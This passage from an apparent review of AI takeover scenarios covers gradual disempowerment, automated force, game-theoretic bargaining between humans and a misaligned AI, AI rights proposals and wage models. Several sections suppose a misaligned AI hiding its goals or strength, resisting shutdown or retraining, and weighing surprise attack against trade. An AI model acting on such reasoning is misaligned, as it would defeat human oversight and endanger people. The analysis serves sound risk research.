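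Governments would adopt AI because it might make administration faster and cheaper, and because a country that relied on human soldiers and planners could fall behind its rivals. AI officials would also not take bribes or build their own following. Relative disempowerment could look like good government, with less crime, less corruption and better public services. Elections would continue, but politicians would mostly approve what AI systems recommended. Under absolute disempowerment, the state would pursue its own survival and treat people as a nuisance or a security risk.

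The largest change would be in the use of force. At present, even dictators are limited by their need for soldiers' obedience. A government that orders its soldiers to fire on a crowd needs thousands of people to obey, and many of them have relatives among the public. They might refuse, or stand aside while others overthrow the government.

Suppose a country has 200,000 soldiers and police officers, and 10,000 retire each year. The government buys machines instead of recruiting replacements. After fifteen years, 50,000 people remain, mostly in offices. The president has the same legal powers as before, and no one has used force. But orders that once took thousands of people to carry out now take only machines, and the people who could have refused them have gradually retired.

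Who gains from this depends on whose instructions the machines follow. If they obey the president personally, the country has moved closer to dictatorship, but a human is still in charge. It becomes an AI takeover only if officials can no longer check or override the systems that direct the machines. This could also happen gradually, for example if commanders relied on AI to tell them what was going on and had no other source of information.

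In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) apply the argument to armed forces. They expect military leaders to conclude repeatedly that a faster and possibly cheaper machine should replace a human operator, and that keeping the human would be irresponsible. To show what could be lost, they use the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Procedure required him to notify his superiors of an attack. Instead, he correctly reported a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether an automated system could allow that kind of disobedience.

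One case can show that a refusal matters, but not how often human judgement prevents disasters, and a different officer might have caused one. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that countries might insist in arms control talks that their *enemies* keep humans in charge of weapons, since even a hostile officer may be safer than a machine that nobody understands. Inspectors would struggle to check this. They can measure radiation from a warhead, but they have no accepted test of what an AI will do in a crisis.

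Replacing soldiers this way could be entirely peaceful, but using the machines would not be. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-run police to predict unrest and stop it before it becomes serious, which could mean arresting the organisers. Even if the police never acted, people might stay at home because they knew what would happen if they protested. Shulman made a similar point when he objected that the language of Christiano's essay hid the role of force. A takeover that depended on automated police would be peaceful only if people never seriously tried to reverse it.

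### How losses spread

In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025), an essay about a year and a half of discussing the idea, Jan Kulveit criticizes the usual answer to each of these problems, which is that another institution will fix it. For example, if people lose their wages, the state can pay them, and if the state stops responding to them, public opinion can force it to. He writes that each answer sounds reasonable on its own, but people give it without asking whether the institution they are relying on has the same problem.

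An invented example shows how a loss of human influence could spread from the economy to politics. An insurer replaces 9,000 of its 10,000 claims handlers with AI and saves $500 million a year. Parliament then considers a bill that would require a person to review every rejected claim. The bill would cost the insurer $200 million a year, so the insurer spends $20 million on lobbyists and on advertisements about faster payouts. The handlers' union would have fought for the bill, but it has lost nine-tenths of its members and their fees, and the bill fails. Other insurers then automate because they can't match the first one's prices. The treasury now collects less tax from claims handlers and more from insurers' profits, so when the bill returns, the finance minister opposes it too.

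Nobody in this example wants people in general to lose influence, and an attempted remedy can make the loss worse. If the state supports the people who have lost their jobs, it replaces their wages but leaves them dependent on a state that no longer relies on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the government.

The same connections could also help people. The 9,000 former handlers can still vote, and they might make the bill an election issue. Davidson asked why three institutions that mostly serve people today wouldn't keep each other serving people. The best answer is that they share a cause of failure. If each had an independent 20% chance of failing, the probability that all three would fail would be $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. If the end of human usefulness would make either all three fail or none, that probability would be 20%. Institutions can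 check one another only if they don't all weaken for the same reason. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect some shared weakening, but they don't measure how much.

### Two other slow routes

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's earlier paper, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, reaches a related conclusion. It describes an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which smaller harms wear society down until some event causes an irreversible collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) lists the harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario: manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic instability, and violations of people's rights.

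Kasirzadeh's account ends with institutions breaking down, while in *Gradual Disempowerment* they may keep working very well for purposes other than people's. Her scenario is less relevant to a peaceful takeover because a collapse might leave nobody in control, not even AI, and would probably involve a lot of violence.

Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that short-sighted policy could gradually erode human influence. AI systems that choose what officials and voters see would favour whatever gets attention, so governments would spend money on visible crises and neglect slow problems. Experts in prevention would leave or move to emergency work. With fewer people able to question AI advice, officials would rely on it more. The systems would also keep the values people first gave them, even after people had changed their minds,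 because nobody would have the skill or authority to revise those values.

Sahoo puts the loss of expertise into an equation. Let $C_t$ be people's capacity in year $t$ to question and change AI recommendations, and $D_t$ the share of decisions that they delegate. Then

$$C_{t+1} = C_t(1 - \delta D_t - \alpha u_t),$$

where $u_t$ is 1 if people don't use their capacity that year and 0 if they do. Sahoo sets $\delta$ at 0.08 and $\alpha$ at 0.09. If people delegate every decision, their capacity falls by 17% a year and halves in less than four years. In Sahoo's simulations, it passes a point of no return after about 18 years, or about 25 if people have formal ways to contest decisions.

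We can learn almost nothing about real governments from these dates, because the equation has terms that reduce capacity and none that rebuild it, so it can only produce decline or a standstill. The evidence for the rates is also poor. One of the studies Sahoo cites for monthly losses of skill, *No Temporal Decay in Verbal Short-Term Memory*, argues that short-term memory does not decay over time. The mechanism is still worth taking seriously, since a government that never makes difficult decisions without AI may lose the ability to do so.

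### Would people resist?

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, has a similar objection to the whole approach. He argues that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, counts only feedback that makes the problem worse. He thinks their accounts treat people as passive while they lose power. Many systems also have feedback that corrects them, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room. In society, layoffs can lead to strikes, which can lead to new rules.

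Jedlička expects organised resistance, as in earlier periods of rapid technical change, when English workers broke looms and threshing machines. Some has already begun. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded protection from AI, and other opponents have gone on hunger strike or tried to spoil training data. AI also threatens skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. People whose jobs depend on the AI industry would defend it, and he imagines open conflict between "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals".

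People can also act on a prediction before it comes true. A bank may fail because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Jedlička thinks fear of superintelligence could have the opposite effect and lead people to prevent it. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such expectations become strong enough to change how AI develops. Warnings about gradual disempowerment might likewise help to prevent it.

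Jedlička doubts that the European Union, the United States and China would all lose control in the same way, as a "global and permanent" loss would seem to require. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over companies and public debate.

His criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, protest and revolution, but they argue that AI would weaken each of them. They also worry that careful countries would fall behind. If two equal economies grow by 3% and 10% a year, the faster one is about five times as large after 25 years. The most powerful countries might then be the ones whose citizens had the least say. But a poorer country with nuclear weapons could probably keep its own system for a long time, and then the loss of human influence wouldn't be global.

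Jedlička doesn't say when resistance would succeed. He accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and that events might follow the gradual path for years before unrest suddenly broke out. A lot may depend on which jobs AI replaces first. Strikes work while employers need workers, and mass protests work best while the police are human. So far AI has taken over office work much faster than police work. If that continues, many people could lose their jobs while human officers still had to decide whether to act against them.

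His objection may count more against a peaceful takeover than against a takeover in general. If people resist successfully, they keep control, but if automated police defeat them, AI may still end up in charge after a takeover that involved force.

### Proposed remedies

Kulveit and colleagues begin with measurement, because people can't respond to a loss they haven't noticed. They suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. Two of the researchers have since helped look for signs of disempowerment in people's conversations with AI. Finding the point beyond which people could no longer recover their influence would be harder, and the paper leaves that to future research.

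Governments could also limit AI's influence directly by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation in important industries. But such rules cost money. The more valuable the work a rule prevents AI from doing, the more a company gains by getting around the rule, and countries without it gain an advantage. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect these measures to serve mostly as stopgaps.

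Other proposals would give people more power, for example through faster democratic procedures or AI delegates that argue for each person's interests. Kulveit and colleagues also want research on "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep a whole civilisation of people and machines working for people. They admit that more democracy might not help if AI-driven culture had already changed what voters wanted, and write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* and calls all the known options horrible.

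Some later suggestions are more specific. Sahoo wants governments to accept some inefficiency by protecting budgets for disaster prevention and reserving some decisions for people, even when AI would be faster, so that people stay in practice. Davidson suggests giving everyone a sum of money from taxes on AI, requiring them to invest it, and letting them spend only the returns. People would then have their own income and wouldn't need a new government payment each year, but they would still depend on the state to protect their investments by law.

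Davidson also disagrees with the aim of keeping people in charge of decisions. He thinks that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a serious mistake. He judges decisions by whether they are good for people and are the ones people would have wanted. Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned with whether people could still change course if the decisions turned out badly.

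### Would honest AI advisers help?

Davidson thinks the disempowerment of all humans is much less likely if AI systems are aligned, because people could ask the systems whether humans were about to lose control. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and perhaps dozens of people run them. Truthful, superintelligent assistants would warn these leaders about what was coming and help them negotiate, and the leaders would have strong selfish reasons to listen. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among a few people.

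A slow process also leaves time to respond. Davidson argues that people will understand the problem better once it has started, and could set millions of AI systems to work on it. He doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long then. Fairly well-aligned systems would help people improve the next ones. Badly misaligned systems would probably sabotage the work, in which case the danger would be an AI that seeks power.

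Kulveit's main reply is to ask whom the AI would be aligned *to*. He expects a large company or a government, rather than an individual, to build a superintelligent adviser, after years in which weaker AI has changed how that organisation works. A government's AI might serve the state as an institution, in which case officials could approve decisions that none of them controls. Or it might serve the president, which would bring the country closer to a personal dictatorship. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't notice that they were losing control to an AI serving the state, and change its goals.

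Part of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit thinks his argument holds if AI does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants reasonably well. He accepts that it fails if AI does what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought. Developers are much closer to achieving the first kind of alignment than the second, so even a large improvement in alignment might not solve the problem.

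Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. In this scenario, about twenty leading AI companies compete, and customers prefer systems that flatter them. The companies gradually stop offering honest answers on subjects that make them look bad, then convince themselves that their products are truthful. People come to believe that AI deserves to inherit the world, or stop caring about what happens in twenty years. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely, because the companies' own staff would want the truth and an AI that has to be accurate wherever people can check it may be accurate elsewhere too.

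Good advice might also fail to change what leaders do. A researcher who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* suggested in the same discussion that a leader might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting an AI take over afterwards. Each leader who accepted would put pressure on the others, who would need power in the short term to survive. Even leaders who wanted to stop might not be able to trust each other. One country's AI would have to inspect another's closely to confirm that it will keep an agreement, and the other country may refuse because it can't tell whether the inspector is a spy. Honest advisers could explain this problem to both governments, but the governments would still need a way to let each other's inspectors in.

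## Game theory: would a superintelligence gain more from peace or from force?

Gradual disempowerment can happen without an AI that wants control, but suppose a misaligned superintelligence does want it and people are in the way. It could fight them or offer them something in return for their cooperation. Political scientists study the same choice between countries using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. One of their puzzles is why wars happen at all, since both sides could usually save lives and money by settling beforehand.

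### The bargaining model

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies political scientist James Fearon's 1995 model of war to AI. In the model, two sides want the same resources. They can fight, with the winner taking whatever is left, or they can agree on a division. Fighting destroys some of the resources, so an agreement leaves more to share.

Let the whole pot be worth 1. The AI would win a war with probability $p$, and the war would destroy a share $d$ of the pot. On average, fighting gives the AI $p(1-d)$ and gives humans $(1-p)(1-d)$. Each side will accept any deal that offers it at least that much. If $x$ is the AI's share, a deal is acceptable to both when

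$$p(1-d) \le x \le p(1-d) + d.$$

This is the bargaining range. The odds of victory determine where it lies, but its width is always $d$, the destructiveness of the war.

| AI's chance of winning | Share that war destroys | What the AI expects from war | What humans expect from war | What humans could keep in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40–60% |
| 99% | 1% | 98.01% | 0.99% | 0.99–1.99% |
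| 99% | 20% | 79.2% | 0.8% | 0.8–20.8% |

When the odds are even and war would destroy a fifth of the pot, both sides prefer any deal that leaves each of them with at least 40%. When the AI is 99% likely to win and war would destroy only 1%, both sides still do better with a deal, but humans can keep at most about 2%. The damage from war matters as much as the odds of winning. If the AI were just as likely to win but war would destroy 20%, it would do better to leave humans a fifth of the pot than to fight.

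The model doesn't determine where in the range the two sides settle. An AI that could make a single final offer would leave humans with the worst deal in that range.

So the model can predict peace and a takeover at the same time. An AI that gets 98% of the world's resources by agreement has probably taken over, even without a fight. It is less clear whether the takeover was peaceful, because the terms depend on what each side would get by fighting, which makes the trade hard to distinguish from a threat. A deal clearly avoids this problem only if people would also have accepted it from an AI too weak to fight.

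### The case for trade

In an April 2024 post in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (Barnett, 2020), a running collection of short online posts, Matthew Barnett argues that misaligned AIs would mostly choose peace. He doubts that any single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects misaligned AIs to campaign for legal rights, take jobs and buy what they want with their wages. He compares them to genetically engineered people, who might become much cleverer than everyone else but would probably still work within existing institutions.

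Barnett also thinks that an AI able to conquer the world might do better not to. It would have to compare the gains from conquest with those from trade, and conquest is wasteful and can fail. Even planning it is dangerous, because every ally the AI recruits might expose the plot. Human weakness makes conquest easier but also less useful, since people who can't threaten the AI don't need to be defeated. Similarly, a billionaire could easily rob a cleaner but would gain very little. AIs might also want to protect property in general, because each generation of AIs will one day be obsolete, and helping to rob obsolete humans would set a precedent for robbing obsolete AIs.

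Tomasik similarly argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that when agents with different values compete for power, each may expect more from a compromise than from a winner-take-all struggle.

An AI's attitude to risk affects how much it would give up for peace. Suppose an AI gets only twice as much value from four times the resources. If it had an even chance of winning everything in a war that destroyed nothing, it would accept a quarter of the resources instead of fighting. With a 99% chance of winning, it would insist on about 98%. An AI's caution therefore helps humans a lot when the outcome of a war is uncertain, but very little when the outcome is nearly certain.

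The costs and benefits that Barnett compares also change over time. At first, people own nearly everything, so there is a lot to take, but they can defend it. Much later, if AIs have become rich by lawful means, people may own so little that robbing them isn't worth a war. The danger is greatest between these two periods, when people still own a great deal but can no longer protect it.

### Replies to Barnett

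Several people have disputed this argument in online discussions with Barnett. One reply is that weak humans can still be dangerous, because they can build another AI with different goals. A superintelligence that didn't care about human armies might still want to stop people from training a rival. It might manage this without violence, by buying the chip factories, or by lobbying for strict licensing of new AI systems and then securing the licences itself. But if people refused to sell or to pass the law, the AI would have a reason to use force that Barnett's billionaire doesn't have.

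Another reply is that a war that is terribly wasteful by human standards might destroy only a tiny share of what an AI hopes to gain, if it hopes to use the energy of whole stars. Suppose that a war sets it back fifty years while it rebuilds factories and power stations. If it expects to use its winnings for a billion years, it loses one part in twenty million to the delay. In the bargaining model, $d$ is then almost zero, and so is the room for a deal. This argument assumes a very patient AI. One that cared 1% less about each year than about the year before would lose about 40% of the prize by waiting fifty years, and would try hard to avoid such a war.

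*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) finds in a formal model that wars tend to be shorter and more decisive, with smaller losses, when attackers have a larger advantage. An AI that invented a weapon with no good defence might therefore face a war with small losses, which would leave only a narrow range of settlements that both sides would prefer to fighting.

The reply that Barnett took most seriously is that a misaligned AI with a lead over people may expect to lose it, because its developers are working on a replacement and on better ways to control it. If it waits, its successor may have different goals. Handing over a lot of power peacefully takes years of negotiation and new laws, whereas an attack works best as a surprise. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* makes the same point about military technology, arguing that a temporary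 advantage in attack is a reason to use it at once and can be enough to take power permanently.

Barnett agreed that this was a real problem and thought it a better argument for expecting sudden violence than the others. But he rejected its assumption that misaligned AIs will all be on the same side. He expects many AIs with different goals, some allied with people, so an AI planning an attack would have to take the others into account.

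AIs' need for stable property rights may not protect people, because the AIs could agree to respect one another's property and divide up what belongs to humans. Barnett's point about precedent is a reason to doubt this, since a weaker AI might fear that it would be next. His point is weaker if the AIs can draw a clear line between themselves and people, or if each is confident of staying strong.

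In a reply to the April 2024 post, Owen Cotton-Barratt took a position between Barnett's and the one more common among people who worry about AI. He agreed with Barnett that a surprise takeover of the whole world isn't very likely, but he thought it was possible and wanted serious work on preventing it. Ryan Greenblatt, who had disputed other parts of the post, endorsed this reply.

### Why the two sides might fight anyway

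Goldstein doesn't think the bargaining model gives strong reasons to expect peace with AI. He describes three problems that could lead to war or make it worse, even if both sides act rationally.

#### Disagreement about strength

A deal has to give each side as much as it *thinks* it could get by fighting. Suppose that war would destroy 20% of the pot. Humans think they have a 90% chance of winning, and the AI thinks it has a 60% chance. Humans then demand at least 72% and the AI demands at least 48%. These add up to 120%, so no division can satisfy both. If $p_A$ and $p_H$ are the chances of winning that the AI and humans each give themselves, the bargaining range disappears when

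$$(p_A + p_H)(1-d) > 1.$$

Goldstein expects unusually large disagreements about AI. Developers measure a system's abilities partly by test scores, but nobody can convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war. People and AI have never fought a war. The fighting might be over computer networks instead of territory, and a biological weapon that devastates a city would not damage a data centre. People also can't read an AI's plans by inspecting its code, because training produces those plans without anybody writing them down.

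Uncertainty alone wouldn't cause a war, because two sides that both thought the odds were about even could still make a deal. But Goldstein expects humans to be overconfident, since many will assume that AI can never be more than an obedient tool, and people who are certain of winning won't see any need to bargain. Both sides also have reasons to bluff, and a bluff is more believable when nobody can measure each side's real strength.

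A superintelligence might be able to estimate the odds very well. It would still have to convince people of them, which could mean revealing abilities they would immediately try to defend against. An AI that doesn't intend to fight may be safer hiding its strength, and people who underestimate it may be happy to keep giving it work.

#### Shifting power

AI systems keep improving, so a deal that reflects today's balance of power may not last. A two-round example shows why this could make people attack an AI that would rather have peace.

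Humans and an AI divide one unit of resources now and another unit later. War destroys 20%, and whoever wins a war now keeps what remains of both units. Humans would win with probability 0.7 now, but only 0.1 later. To them, fighting now is worth

$$0.7 \times (0.8 + 0.8) = 1.12.$$

If humans keep the peace, they can get at most the whole first unit now. Later, they could expect only $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$ from a war, so the AI wouldn't have to offer them more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.08 to them, and they do better to attack.

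The AI would much prefer peace, which gives it 0.92, to an early war, which gives it 0.48 on average. It would promise humans 0.2 of the second unit, which would raise their total to 1.2 and still leave it with 0.8. But once it is stronger, it can break the promise and offer 0.08, and humans know this in advance. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but one side can't trust the other to keep it.

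The result depends on the AI driving the hardest possible bargain later. The AI could give humans up to 0.28 of the second unit and still do no worse than by fighting. If humans expected that much, peace would be worth 1.28 to them and they wouldn't attack. Small changes in the numbers would also remove the humans' reason to attack. If their chance of winning later fell to 0.2 instead of 0.1, peace would be worth 1.16 to them. If war destroyed a quarter of the resources, peace would be worth 1.075 and fighting now 1.05.

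Goldstein therefore suggests capping improvements in AI and limiting the use of AI to build better AI. The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. If the shift is gradual, the two sides may be able to adjust their deal as they go, but a sudden jump in ability leaves no time for that. He cites Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor as a historical example of an attack to prevent such a jump.

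Some deals would also shift power themselves. If an AI agrees to an off switch, it becomes weaker, and people can then demand more. If people let an AI improve itself, it becomes stronger. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on either point, because even a little self-improvement would shift power slightly.

To get around this problem, Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* considers having the United States and China agree to divide future resources while neither knows which of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Automatic systems would monitor and enforce the agreement. People could try to make a similar agreement with AI while they are still stronger, but the enforcement systems would have to keep working against an AI that had become much more capable than the people who designed those systems.

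In practice, people would probably attack by shutting AI systems down, which is much easier now than it may be later. The example treats humanity as one player who sees the danger coming, but real people would first have to agree on a shutdown, which Sabien doubts they could do. A misaligned AI could also hide its goals from them, as the AIs in *AI 2027* do. That scenario stays peaceful for so long partly because most people don't know they have a reason to fight.

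#### Missing focal points

Goldstein's third problem is that a war between people and AI might be hard to limit. Countries at war often observe limits, such as not using nuclear weapons or not crossing a river. They can do this without a formal agreement because certain limits are obvious to both sides. The economist Thomas Schelling called such obvious choices focal points.

Goldstein illustrates this with a simple game. If both sides limit the war, each gets a payoff of 0.4. If neither does, each gets 0.1. If only one side limits the war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Both would prefer a limited war, but each should limit the war only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

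Many of the usual limits on war protect something both sides have. For example, each army spares the other's cities partly to protect its own. An AI may have no cities or civilians, and its data centres may be in the middle of human cities. One of Goldstein's proposals is to give AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. Another is to publish a list in advance of which group of computers counts as equivalent to each human city.

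A lack of limits makes a war worse once it starts, but not necessarily more likely. In the bargaining model, expecting a terrible war increases $d$ and widens the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. Nuclear weapons may have helped to prevent wars in this way, although they would have made any failure catastrophic.

This assumes that both sides act rationally, but Goldstein mentions reasons why they might not. A government whose voters have lost their jobs to AI could attack AI systems to distract those voters from its own failures. Some historians explain Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falkland Islands similarly. Leaders would also have to decide very quickly, which would make mistakes more likely.

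### When one side is vastly stronger

The bargaining model may apply poorly to a true superintelligence. Goldstein limits his argument to AI systems with roughly human abilities. He writes that such models have "no application to humans who step on ant-hills", because the stronger side loses less from a conflict as the gap in power grows.

The formula gives the same result. As the AI's chance of winning approaches 1 and the damage from war approaches zero, the share that humans can demand also approaches zero. If conquering humanity would destroy a millionth of everything the AI hoped to get, it would do better to leave people up to a millionth than to fight them. That might be plenty, since a millionth of the stars in the Milky Way is at least 100,000 stars. But if conquest would destroy nothing, under this model the AI would have no reason to leave people even the Earth.

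Such an AI would not need to bargain with people, but it might not need to fight them either. It could persuade them, or buy what it wanted with money it had earned easily. The model can't show which it would choose when force, persuasion and trade all require almost no effort or resources. Its choice would then depend on its goals and on whether other AIs of similar strength would object.

The arguments about bargaining therefore apply mainly to an earlier period, when AI systems might win a fight with people but would run a real risk of losing. What happens then could still determine how a later superintelligence gets control. If people and early AIs fight, there may never be a peaceful takeover, but if they learn to trade, AI may already own a great deal by the time it no longer needs to trade with people.

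### Would rights for AI keep the peace?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose a way to get through that earlier period. They want the law to let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Companies already have these rights. The argument depends only on how AI systems respond to incentives, not on whether they are conscious.

Under present law, an AI system belongs to the company that made it, and the company can delete or retrain it at any time. It has good reason to do so if the system's goals are slightly wrong, since a replacement that shares more of the company's goals is worth more. The AI, in turn, has a reason to stop this from happening. Salib and Goldstein count both a shutdown by humans and a revolt by AIs as an "attack", so an ordinary software update could be an attack from the AI's side. They give the two sides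 these payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans leave the AIs alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking back and nothing if they don't. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by keeping the peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

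A peace treaty wouldn't solve this problem, because if an AI broke it and defeated humanity, no court would be left to enforce the treaty. Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help either, because it already expects people to shut it down.

#### Protection without property

A simpler reform would ban companies from deleting AI systems but let them keep all the profits from the systems' work. This can work with the payoffs above. If humans give up 1,500 of the 5,000 they would get by attacking, AIs that obey get 1,500, which is more than the 1,000 they would get from mutual conflict. Humans keep 3,500, which is more than they would get by leaving AIs alone.

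But it fails if the payoff for a successful attack is 3,999 instead of 5,000. To keep the AIs obedient, humans would have to give up at least 1,000, leaving them with no more than 2,999. Humans would then do better to leave the AIs alone, in which case the AIs would do better to revolt. Every improvement in the AIs' treatment also leaves humans with less, so the AIs would expect people to withdraw the protection when they had to give up a lot to maintain it.

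#### Many small trades

Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. If either side cheated, a court could make it pay. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each such trade gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking at the start.

The number of trades is only an illustration, but the result depends on how much each side values the future. Salib and Goldstein leave this out and say that including it would generally just mean more trades. That isn't always true. If each trade is worth 0.06% less than the one before because it comes later, the total value of all future trades, even if they go on for ever, is

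$$\frac{3}{0.0006} = 5{,}000.$$

Trade then never beats a successful attack. With one trade a day, this would require an AI to value each year about 20% less than the year before, which is very impatient. With one trade a year, even a patient AI would gain more from a successful attack. For trade to keep the peace, trades must therefore be frequent, or large compared with what an attacker could take.

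Trade also doesn't rule out both sides attacking. If one side expects the other to attack, it still does better to attack too, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, an AI should keep the peace only if it thinks humans are more than 50% likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold falls to about 17%. Large gains from trade thus make peace more robust, but the two sides still need some trust in each other. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could help by acting as a focal point, because everyone knows what it says and expects others to follow it.

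They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These results support the general idea, but everyone involved had something to offer the others, and no one was about to become thousands of times more capable than the rest.

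#### When people have nothing left to sell

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if humans can no longer offer AIs anything. AIs could buy land and minerals from people for a while, but that reason for peace ends once the AIs own those resources. After that, people would need to sell their work.

Salib and Goldstein think people could keep selling their work to AIs for longer than many expect, even if AI becomes better at every job. Suppose that in an hour an AI can do either $1,000 worth of medical research or ten sets of accounts. It gives up $100 of research for each set of accounts it does, so it gains by paying a person $50 to do one instead. This works only while AI is scarce. If the computing power for another set of accounts costs $5, the AI will never pay a person more than $5, which may not be enough to live on.

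Peace could also break down before trade ends if both sides know which trade will be the last. After that trade, neither side has future trade to lose by attacking. Each may then want to attack just before the other does, which removes the reason to keep the peace at the trade before that, and so on back to the first trade. Salib and Goldstein avoid this problem by assuming that nobody knows when trade will end, but a superintelligence might be able to predict this quite accurately.

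#### Objections to the proposal

A further objection comes from Goldstein's own work on shifting power. An AI that can own property can buy computers, factories and perhaps influence over politicians. Each purchase makes it stronger, but in the model the payoff for attacking stays at 5,000 however rich the AI becomes. If that payoff rose with the AI's strength, trade might have to become more valuable to match the increase.

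Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI with property has something to lose, so courts could fine it for fraud or violence. Lawmakers could also impose other duties on it, including limits on how much power it acquires. They expect the rights to do more good than harm wherever they have any effect. Their argument seems most plausible while human courts can still enforce a judgment against an AI. Once courts can't do that, fines will no longer deter the AI, and it will keep whatever it has bought.

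Companies may not want the proposal either. *AXRP's Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety (2025)*, a podcast interview, discusses whether they could profit from making AIs that have rights. A company that spends billions of dollars on a system expects to keep what the system earns. It might demand a large share of the AI's income as repayment, but the more it takes, the less the AI gains from staying peaceful. The company also gets all the benefit of replacing a system with a better one, while everyone shares the risk that the old system will fight back. It may therefore take that risk more often than is good for society.

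The proposal also conflicts with a proposed remedy for gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting the assets that AI can own, so that people keep their influence over the economy. Salib and Goldstein want AI to own assets so that it has a reason not to attack. Property rights might prevent a violent takeover but make a peaceful one easier, because they would let an AI such as the imaginary farmland buyer hold the land in its own name. A ban on AI ownership would prevent that, but would also leave a misaligned AI with less to lose from a war.

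## Economic models of lawful accumulation

An AI that chose trade over force would have to become very rich before it could control much. How easily it could do so depends partly on what happens to wages, because most people get their income from work and would have little to bargain with if machines could do all of it.

### Wages under full automation

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides human work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing power a machine needs for each. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all of them. In the model, machines start with the tasks that need the least computing power and take on more demanding ones each year. Producing anything takes a mix of tasks, and extra work on one is a poor substitute for work on another. As long as machines are plentiful and some tasks still need people, employers compete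 for workers and wages stay high.

Let $\Phi$ be the share of tasks that machines can do, $K$ the amount of capital (machines, buildings and so on) and $L$ the amount of labour. Labour stays scarce as long as

$$\frac{K}{L} > \frac{\Phi}{1-\Phi}.$$

The simulations start with 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour. If nobody added capital, labour would stop being scarce once machines could do 82% of tasks. Some people would then have to do work that machines could also do, and a unit of labour would earn only what a unit of capital earns, which with these numbers is about 36% of the starting wage. Adding capital raises the 82% threshold, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation.

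| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise roughly with output, by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, but never all | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

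In the AGI scenarios the economy ends up growing by 18% a year. Labour's share of income starts at 66%. After wages collapse, they stay flat while output keeps growing, so labour's share eventually halves about every four years.

If a scarce resource such as minerals or land accounts for a tenth of output, wages peak after about ten years, even when some tasks always need people. But wages could keep growing after machines became able to do everything if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges.

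Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also expects labour's share of income to fall to zero, but not total wages. His model separates work that growth depends on, such as producing energy, from work it can do without, such as crafts or hospitality. Machines eventually do every task of the first kind, sometimes alongside people. No worker can earn more than it would cost to do the same work with computers, so labour's share shrinks as the supply of computing power grows.

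Restrepo puts a human brain at up to $10^{18}$ operations per second and all the world's computers at about $10^{21}$. If ten billion people each counted for $10^{18}$, labour's share could be at most about 1% once computers reached $10^{30}$, about a billion times their current total.

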